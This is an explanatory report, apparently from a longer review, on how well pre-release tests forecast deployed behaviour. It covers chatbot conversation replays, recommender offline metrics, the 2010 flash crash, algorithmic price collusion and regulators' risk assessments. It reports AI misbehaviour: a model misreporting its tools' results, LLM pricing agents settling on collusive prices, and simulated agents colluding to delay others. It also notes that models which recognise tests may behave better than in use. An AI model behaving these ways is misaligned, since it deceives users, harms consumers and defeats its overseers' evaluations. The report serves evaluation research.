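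Williams and colleagues had registered a comparison between their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. On average, the forecasts were no better than that assumption (p = 0.66). The forecasts from replayed conversations were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The team had revised these forecasts after the release but before anyone looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts had shown no advantage either.

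Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change most in frequency, and forecasts of large changes are only partly reliable. The replayed conversations correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often. They also predicted that two behaviours, presenting untrue information as true and using the browser as a calculator, would become much less common, but both became more common.

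### Faulty test or changed conversations

The forecast for the calculator behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. To separate the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues made two further comparisons after release.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's replayed replies and its real replies, both in conversations from GPT-5.4's release | The model and the mix of conversations | Flaws in the test environment, such as tools that work differently |
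| GPT-5.4's replayed replies in GPT-5.2 conversations and in GPT-5.4 conversations | The model and the test environment | The effect of changed conversations |

Flaws in the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects that the main flaw was generating replies with different software from the live product, and it has since corrected this.

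The second comparison comes close to measuring how much a feedback loop can make such a forecast less accurate. In terms of the distribution map described earlier, it measures the error that comes from assuming the new model will face the same data as the old one, as a replay does. That error was modest, even though it reflected seasonal changes and news as well as users' reactions to the model. This is evidence against the broadest form of Matias and Wright's claim, because a test that held users' messages fixed still gave useful forecasts of some outputs.

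But the comparison covered a small change, from one version of ChatGPT to the next, and the team measured outcomes only from the 7th to the 21st day after release. Users might adapt more to a model with new abilities, or over a year.

A replay also stops before the user can answer. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early trials. This is reasonable evidence that the missing turns were not the main source of error for behaviours a grader can recognise in one reply. It is weaker evidence about how users change, because a program has to write the user's side of any extra turns, and simulated users have the faults described above.

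Users' adaptation might matter for emotional dependence. The replays predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. These two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether users had changed or the test environment was wrong. Even if the predicted rate is accurate, a growing harm could go unnoticed. If a chatbot encourages dependence in 10 of every 100,000 replies and its users start chatting twice as much, they receive twice as many such replies while the rate stays the same.

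Models rarely identify replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replays.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step depends on files and online services that may have changed. OpenAI had a language model imitate those files and services for its internal coding agent. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, another model asked to pick the real version from a pair did no better than chance. If the test used real tools instead, an untested agent could do damage during the test.

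Outside researchers can use the method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for the GPT-5 models were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. Even conversations more than a year old gave a rough idea of which behaviours would be common.

### Past clicks and future sales

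Developers of recommender systems have also long asked whether a score on past clicks predicts results with live users. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that the records contain very few of the possible combinations of users and items, and that the items users saw were not a fair sample. The score also depends on how researchers filter the records and divide them into training and test data.

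Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, nevertheless found that offline metrics could predict live results at OTTO, a large online shop. They trained one recommender that could give more weight to predicting clicks or to predicting purchases. They then tested five settings for two weeks, each on a different random group of users, with about 26.5 million impressions in total.

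Wilm and Normann's offline click score was the share of cases in which the product someone clicked next was among the recommender's top 20. A setting with a 1% higher score got 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. If these relationships held for a 5% higher score, clicks would rise by 4.5% and purchases per click would fall by 1%, so purchases would rise by about 3.5%. A company that looked only at clicks would overestimate the benefit. Wilm and Normann predicted sales better by multiplying the click score by a second score, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to a purchase.

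The five settings belonged to one recommender in one shop, so the experiment does not show that offline scores can rank very different designs. Wilm and Normann cite earlier studies in which offline scores failed to carry over to live use. Two weeks is also a short time for shoppers to change their habits in response to new recommendations.

Offline evaluation can sometimes identify the better of two algorithms more reliably than an A/B test, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026). In an A/B test, different people use each algorithm, so one may get more eager shoppers by chance. An offline comparison scores both algorithms on the same records, so an unusual sample tends to shift both scores in the same direction.

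Suppose each algorithm's result has a standard error of 1 point in an A/B test and 2 points offline. The A/B errors are independent, but the offline errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference between the algorithms is then 1.4 points in the A/B test (√2) and only 0.9 points offline (√(2 × 2² × 0.1)). The offline test therefore compares the algorithms more precisely, even though it measures each one less precisely. This advantage applies only to random error, so it does not solve the film service's problem, described earlier, of viewers who respond to a new algorithm in a new way.

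Companies therefore often use offline scores as a filter. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a funnel in which offline estimates, which take few resources, eliminate most candidates, and only the rest reach a live experiment. A score can be useful for this even if it is wrong about the size of every effect, as long as it usually ranks the candidates correctly.

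### Nubank's filter for chatbots

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests the chatbots that handle questions about bank cards. Simulated customers talk to each version, and a program generates the responses when the chatbot looks up or changes a record. Versions that do well enough compared with the current one can proceed to a live A/B test. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

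The team first tried the simulator on four versions that customers had already used. The simulated failure rates correlated with the real ones at 0.74. This is weak evidence, because with only four versions, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly in the same direction about 13% of the time. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last.

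The simulated conversations were not very realistic. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. A simulator that writes unlike real customers may still give useful results, as with GPT-4o in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Simulation succeeded most clearly when Nubank used it to choose a new language model for its chatbot. The team tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose initially failed 35.2% of the time on one measure, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, but rewriting the instructions reduced these failures. In a live test, the new model raised the share of customers who resolved their case without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

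An earlier live test is less informative about the simulator. In simulation, the fifth version of a new chatbot transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first. When the new chatbot went live, satisfaction was 36.7 points higher than with the old one, on a scale from −100 to 100. But the old one was a separate chatbot that handled fewer kinds of request, so this result does not show whether the fifth version was better than the first.

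A filter can also reject good versions. If Nubank releases only the versions that pass, it never learns whether customers would have preferred a rejected one. It could find out by occasionally giving a small group of customers a rejected version that seemed harmless.

### Which forecasts hold, and for how long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world. It gives three reasons: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail.

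Some of this gap comes from incomplete testing rather than feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models trained to sound warm made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. It concludes that some harms appear only in deployment. But a developer who knew about these errors could test for them before release, without users. The same is true of the report's example of people getting around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Better tests without users can reduce this part of the gap, but not the part that arises because users later change.

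The studies above also differ in how far ahead they checked their predictions.

| Target | Result | Period checked |
|---|---|---|
| How often a chatbot misbehaves | Usually right within a factor of two to five, but no better on average than the previous rate for GPT-5.4 | Three weeks after release, and about seven weeks in a retrospective check |
| Whether a large change in misbehaviour will be up or down | Usually right | The same |
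| Clicks and sales under different settings of one recommender | Right about the direction, and roughly about the size | Two weeks |
| Whether an agent completes a customer's task | Often too optimistic, and worse for some groups of people | One conversation |
| Whether a patient reaches the right answer with a model's help | Poor | One conversation |

None of these studies tried to predict how users' habits or beliefs would change over months. The evidence therefore supports forecasts of a model's behaviour a few weeks ahead, for an updated product with familiar users. A developer with a new kind of product has no old conversations or clicks to replay, so has to rely on simulated users or data from something else.

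A company can update its short-term forecast before every release by replaying its latest conversations. But changes too small to notice in any one forecast can add up, as with the trading algorithm's order size, so the company would also have to compare each release with the first one.

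## What happens when deployed algorithms respond to one another

A company can replay its own users' conversations, but it usually has no copy of the other companies' programs that its program will interact with. Running the two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules together would have revealed the runaway loop in minutes, but neither seller had the other's rule. Faults like this are a reason to test whole systems as well as their parts, when someone can assemble the whole system.

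### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no economic news could explain the fall. In findings published that September, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to one large order and other traders' responses to it, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

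At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

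Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell by about 3%. The high-speed programs then began rapidly buying contracts and reselling them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The futures exchange's automatic circuit breaker then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Some shares kept falling because they had so few buyers. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and was back near $40 a minute later.

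The selling program's rule made a reinforcing loop possible because it increased sales when volume rose, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb more. If each contract the program sold led to five contracts of trading among other programs a minute later, it would sell another 0.45 contracts (9% of 5), and the effect would soon die out. If each sale led to twelve contracts of trading, the program would sell another 1.08, and its sales would grow from minute to minute. A test on the previous week's volumes would have shown the program selling exactly 9%, as intended, but would have missed the loop because those volumes could not respond to the program's sales.

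In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. The high-speed traders' purchases were related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. Someone running a test on the earlier days' data could therefore have predicted fairly well how these traders would respond to prices, but not where prices would go.

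The intermediaries also had limited capacity. Over the four days, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the sell order. Each firm knew how much it was willing to hold, but none could see the total across all firms. For a joint test, knowing that total would have been more important than having an exact copy of every program.

### What remains disputed about the crash

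In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders he did not intend to fill. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because he placed them far from the current price. Using order data accurate to the millisecond, they found that orders that far away had little or no relationship with later prices. They also found that the data were consistent with the regulators' explanation.

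They found another possible cause. From about the start of the crash, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell further behind. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders might have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the data, or frantic trading might have caused the delays. The labels appeared shortly after the five-second halt, so it is hard to tell whether the halt, the labels or both ended the crash.

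A third paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets had broken down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in others (Menkveld, 2017). When they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price has to fall further to attract them. This account is compatible with the sell order being the trigger, but it gives a different reason why the market could not absorb it.

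A conventional stress test might not have caused a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. The market was under stress on both days, and prices followed similar paths over the same hour of the afternoon, except that the market did not crash on the second day.

They also point out that nobody can replicate the crash, because analysts do not have the specifications of the programs that were trading. Researchers can only build substitutes for those programs. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011), in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, reconstructed the main elements of the day in nine simulations. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that crashes when high-speed traders outnumber long-term investors by too much, but they say other explanations are possible. If several models can reproduce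 the same crash, reproducing it is weak evidence that any one of them could predict the next.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can do harm that is harder to notice than a crash, which is obvious within minutes. They can settle at prices that are a little too high and stay there. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can do this in a simulated market without any instruction to cooperate.

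The programs used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices in recent rounds. It tries different prices, sometimes at random. After each round, it adjusts its estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just made plus the profit it now estimates for later rounds.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same simulated market, so its figures show why high prices can last. Each unit costs a seller $1. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The middle row of the table is calculated from the paper's demand formula.

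| Prices in one round | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92, as a monopolist owning both would | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| A charges $1.66 and B charges $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22.3 | $22.3 |

Seller A gains $7.4 in the first round by cutting its price. If B responds by starting a price war at $1.47, A then earns $11.5 less in every round than it would have at $1.92. If A expects the price war to last forever, the cut is profitable only if A values a dollar of the next round's profit at less than about 39 cents today (7.4 ÷ (41.2 − 22.3) = 0.39). Q-learning estimates include later profits, so a program can learn that price cuts do not raise profit overall. The programs in the 2020 study followed strategies that resembled rewards and punishments. They responded to a price cut with low prices of their own, then gradually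 raised them again.

Testing the program in isolation could give the opposite result. If the tester keeps the rival's price at $1.92, undercutting the rival never starts a price war, so the program learns to charge $1.66. The tester would conclude that the program competes hard, although two such programs might keep prices close to the monopoly level after release.

### Pricing by language models

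Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and rivals can easily exploit them, so economists doubted that companies would use them to set prices. A language model needs no such training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They gave each copy recent prices and its own sales and profits, and let it leave notes for its next round. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

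The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version told the model not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a seller who charges less than a competitor typically sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. With the second, they averaged $1.69, 15% above the competitive price.

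The reminder gave the model no new information. GPT-4 answered yes in all 20 trials with each version when asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the model emphasised, since its notes mentioned avoiding a price war more often with the first version. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers restarted the runs from earlier points and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

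A third version of the instructions kept the wording of the second and added that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. In theory this should make price cuts more attractive, but prices again averaged $1.69, and the model's notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. A regulator would struggle to predict such effects by reading the instructions, and asking the model would not help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

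The August 2026 revision includes a test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the first version of the instructions. The model's prices averaged $1.79, 22% above the competitive level, so the problem remained after two years of progress in language models.

### When the rivals are different

Both sellers in these experiments usually had the same model and instructions, but real competitors may not. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

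| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
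| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The earlier arithmetic helps explain the effect of patience. High prices last only if every seller values future profits enough. If one seller values a dollar of the next round's profit at 30 cents, it gains by cutting its price, however patient its rival is. Unequal access to data also weakens cooperation, because a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble telling when to retaliate.

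A test with two identical agents would therefore have overstated the price rise by a factor of two or three in a market where sellers differed in patience or data. But a tester could not assume that every difference lowers prices. When one seller had a larger model, it tended to lead and the other followed, and they ended up charging almost as much as two equal sellers. Adding a third seller slowed cooperation but raised the eventual price.

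Keppo and colleagues found that patience mattered, whereas a preference for early profits had no effect in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, possibly because an instruction to maximise profit over a short period is stronger than a remark that earlier profits are preferable.

Fish and colleagues also had a seller using their first version of the instructions compete with one using the second, which included the reminder about low prices. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the reminder charged less and earned more. A firm that compared the two versions in use might switch to the second, which would bring prices down somewhat. An experiment with fixed instructions leaves out this damping loop, in which people change the instructions in response to results.

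### Petrol stations and online shops

In *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany. Their main result, as Keppo and colleagues summarise it, is that pricing software raised margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. The stations did not announce when they began using the software, so the researchers inferred the dates from changes in how prices moved. This makes the result less certain than one from an experiment that assigned the software at random.

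If the result is right, staged release has a weakness. Suppose a supplier first tries its software at one station in each two-station town. Margins do not rise, so the supplier concludes that the software is harmless to drivers and sells it to the other stations. Prices go up only after that. The supplier could have found this out sooner by equipping both stations in a few towns, as in the group randomisation described earlier.

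Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* (2025) examines sellers on Amazon, many of whom used simple rules that undercut the cheapest rival. By themselves, these rules push prices down. Some sellers added a rule that regularly raised their price again, and rivals' undercutting rules then raised their prices too. The study shows that interacting programs can keep prices high, but not that they learned to do so by themselves, since a person had designed the strategy.

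In its review *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority names these two papers as the real-world studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion, and says that researchers have reached no overall consensus. It also describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. High prices where sellers use pricing software can therefore result from an ordinary illegal agreement. To distinguish such an agreement from collusion that the algorithms arrived at themselves, an investigator needs the sellers' messages as well as their code.

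### AI agents with different owners

Companies are beginning to use AI agents to negotiate, buy and schedule as well as set prices. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal interfere with one another, as when two delivery agents send vans to the same customer. In conflict, agents with different goals do damage that all of them would have preferred to avoid. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as when pricing agents keep prices high.

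Huang, Jiang and colleagues looked for 15 such failures in controlled simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They repeated each simulation several times, changing only the conditions of interaction, such as who could message whom, and keeping the agents' roles and goals the same.

In one simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee to secure their place in the queue. Two agents sometimes gave each other priority and repeatedly delayed the rest. In another simulation, a group's majority opinion prevailed over an expert minority even when the moderator initially disagreed with the majority. When one agent appeared to have authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's plan.

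The agents did well with clear instructions, and also with very vague ones, because they then worked out their own arrangements. They did worst with partly clear instructions, because their own arrangements clashed with the roles they had received. A developer who tested only clear and very vague instructions would have missed the problem.

Huang and colleagues report that failures were frequent and that warnings against collusion or unfairness often did not prevent them. They recommend rules that the environment enforces. For example, the computing service could limit how often one agent may pay to move up the queue. But the researchers designed each simulation to make a particular failure possible, so their results are a poor estimate of how often these failures would happen in a typical company.

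There is much less evidence from deployed agents. Keppo and colleagues say that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The flash crash and the runaway book prices, which both involved much simpler programs, are still better documented than any failure between language-model agents with different owners.

### Simulating the whole system

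In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues advise organisations that control all their own agents. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and recommend combining simulations with other evidence, then testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do.

Testing agents separately can easily miss monoculture collapse, in which agents that share a model fail in the same way. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of invoices, and three reviewing agents each catch 80% of mistakes. If the reviewers miss mistakes independently, about 4 in 10,000 invoices get through with a mistake (0.05 × 0.2³). If all three use the same model and miss the same mistakes, 100 in 10,000 do (0.05 × 0.2). Each reviewer would get the same score in separate tests either way, but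 a joint test would reveal the difference.

A joint simulation has to be valid as well as complete. Reid and colleagues want testers to ask whether a simulation measures what it is supposed to measure, gives consistent results and agrees with what happens in use. In the pricing experiments, sellers with models of different sizes took much longer to settle on high prices than sellers with models of the same size. A simulation may therefore overstate the price rise if its sellers are more alike than the real ones, or understate it if the simulation is too short.

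*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways in which agents violate the assumptions of ordinary software tests. Agents' behaviour varies between runs, failures arise between components, goals such as "act helpfully" are vague, the environment changes, and behaviour can drift over time. Of the 262 papers reviewed, 105 focused on behaviour. The fewest, 14, focused on whether test results stay valid over time, which is the problem that matters most for slow feedback loops.

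A developer can allow for a simulation's errors with a safety factor, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Suppose a company simulates 20,000 orders passing between its purchasing and payment agents, and 4 of them end in a duplicate payment. That is 2 in 10,000, but the simulated system's true rate could be as high as 5 in 10,000 because of chance. If failures in use have been up to five times as common as in the company's past simulations, it should prepare for 25 in 10,000. If its staff can correct only 10 duplicate payments per 10,000 orders, the company should start by sending less than half of its orders through the agents.

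Multiplying a simulation's final result to allow for error does not work when a loop is close to its threshold. Suppose a simulation of the 2010 selling program had found that each contract sold led to six contracts of trading a minute later. The program would then sell 9% of that volume, or another 0.54 contracts, and each initial sale would lead to about 2.2 sales in total (1/(1 − 0.54)). If the real number were twelve, twice the simulated number, sales would keep growing and eventually exceed any multiple of 2.2.

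The developer should instead apply the factor to the strength of the loop, as with the safety margin for the dieting videos. To stay safe at twelve contracts of trading per sale, the program would have to keep its share of volume below 8.3% (1/12), or stop selling when the price fell too far. Developers also need a record of past errors to set a safety factor, and a company with a new kind of system has none, so its first factor is little more than a guess.

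### Who can run a joint test

In a later paper for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid and colleagues divide deployments by who governs the agents. A single organisation that governs all of them can run them together before release and after every update. If the agents deal with customers, the test still has to include real or simulated people, which is difficult. Component tests remain useful because a joint test can show that the system fails without showing which part to repair.

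When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, a joint test is possible but harder. A stock exchange, for example, could require its members to submit their trading programs, then run them together in a sealed environment so that no firm saw another's code. EU trading rules already require each firm to carry out tests, but these do not include rivals' actual programs. Members might object to handing over trade secrets, even to the exchange. They could also change their programs the day after the test, so the exchange would have to repeat the test often and check that the programs in use were the ones it had tested.

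In an open market, nobody has a complete list of the participants, so a simulation can miss important combinations even when the known ones are easy to test. If a seller has ten interchangeable rivals and each uses one of four known pricing programs, a computer could easily simulate all 286 possible mixes. But a rival might use a fifth program that the seller has never seen, or change its program in response to the seller's own release. A joint simulation can therefore find combinations that fail, but it cannot establish that the seller's program is safe alongside programs that were not included.

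A seller in an open market can still guarantee some things about its own program. If either bookseller had set a maximum price of $200, a test in isolation could have confirmed that its program never charged more, whatever the rival did. The guarantee covers that program's outputs but not its effects on everyone else. If every trading firm told its program to stop buying when prices fell by 3%, each firm could verify the rule in isolation, and the rule might protect it from a bad day. But a 3% fall would then cause every firm to stop buying at once.

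## Whether impact and risk assessments have caught feedback harms

A regulator who read every trading firm's rules might notice that all the firms stop buying after the same 3% fall, which no firm could learn by testing its own program. Impact and risk assessments are meant to find such effects before they do harm, and some governments have now required them long enough for there to be a record to examine.

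The record covers four possible outcomes: a company carries out an assessment, the assessment identifies a harmful feedback loop, the company changes its product, and the harm falls. Evidence of one outcome is not evidence of the next. For example, a platform could correctly report that its feed draws some teenagers towards dieting videos, and respond with a warning that they all ignore.

| Case | Assessment | Feedback harm named | Product changed | Harm fell |
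|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards, 2024 | None supplied before launch | By the regulator | Yes, TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU | Unknown |
| TikTok's main app, 2024–2026 | Several | In part | TikTok added safeguards that the regulator considers ineffective | Unknown |
| Hiring tools in New York City, since 2023 | Few employers published one | No, the audits compare selection rates | Some employers stopped using the tools | Unknown |

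### TikTok's rewards for watching

In April 2024 TikTok launched the app TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to give to creators (Lacourt, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, 2024). TikTok said that it limited rewards to adults who had verified their age, counted at most an hour of videos a day towards them, and capped them at about one euro, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

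The scheme could have strengthened at least two feedback loops. People who watch more give the recommender more information about their tastes, which helps it choose videos that keep them watching. Each invited friend could also invite others. The European Commission worried mainly about addiction, especially among children.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the pre-launch assessment that the Digital Services Act requires for high-impact new functions. TikTok did not provide one, and on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within two days. The case ended 105 days after it opened, when TikTok's promises to withdraw the scheme permanently and not replace it with an equivalent became legally binding (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards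 programme from the EU*, 2024).

This case is good evidence that a duty to assess can change a product, because the missing report gave the Commission its grounds for acting so quickly. It does not show that assessment improves foresight, since nobody had measured how the rewards affected people's habits and the Commission did not have to forecast how many users would become addicted. If TikTok had submitted a poor assessment on time, the Commission would have had to show what was wrong with it, which takes much longer.

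### Addictive design and rabbit holes

The European Commission reached preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design almost two years after opening a wider case against the company in February 2024. The findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok had assessed its risks, but according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. In RTÉ's *European Commission accuses TikTok of creating 'addictive design'*, an EU official describes serious shortcomings in several of the company's risk reports.

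TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It pointed to a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, guided meditation that interrupts their feeds after 10 p.m. and night-time limits on notifications. It also cited a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health.

Both sides left out the most useful evidence, which is how TikTok's design and safeguards change what teenagers do. TikTok listed its safeguards but did not show whether teenagers who encounter them go to bed any earlier. Some of the Commission's evidence has a similar gap. A French parliamentary report found that 8% of 12- to 15-year-olds spent more than five hours on TikTok, which shows heavy use but not how much of it the design causes. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission turned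 to Meta's platforms in July 2026.

In November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings about a feedback loop itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is content about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the trend "what I eat in a day", so a moderator checking each one separately would approve them all. Officials said that such videos can look harmless individually and do damage through repetition.

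The Commission considers TikTok's tools for damping this loop too weak. In its view, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and the company's own methods of varying the feed are ineffective (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and said they did not need the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, but this also means outsiders cannot check how strong the loop was.

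According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had neither analysed them properly nor put suitable safeguards in place. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that Amnesty International had also documented how the feed could draw children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty published the first of its studies in November 2023, three years before the Commission's findings.

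The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok told the Associated Press that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It can still contest them before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Officials told reporters that the case had inspired part of the KIDS Act, a bill introduced in September 2026 that would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement.

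### Safeguards described and effects measured

Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act assess their own risks every year, and independent auditors then examine their compliance, as *Doing Audits Right* (2025) sets out. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first published reports in March 2025. It complained that the reports focused on harmful posts and contained too little about design risks, such as those from recommender systems, and too little data to show whether safeguards worked.

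A platform can describe a safeguard without measuring its effect. For example, it might report that users can tap a "not interested" button to see fewer videos of a certain kind. To measure the button's effect, it could ignore taps from a random tenth of users for a week. Suppose dieting videos then make up 12% of the feed for users whose taps count and 13% for the others. The button works as designed, but it removes only about one dieting video in thirteen. If the gap has disappeared a week later, the feedback loop has cancelled the button's effect. The Commission described a button whose effect disappeared in this way.

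### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. Employers must also notify applicants and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

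In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

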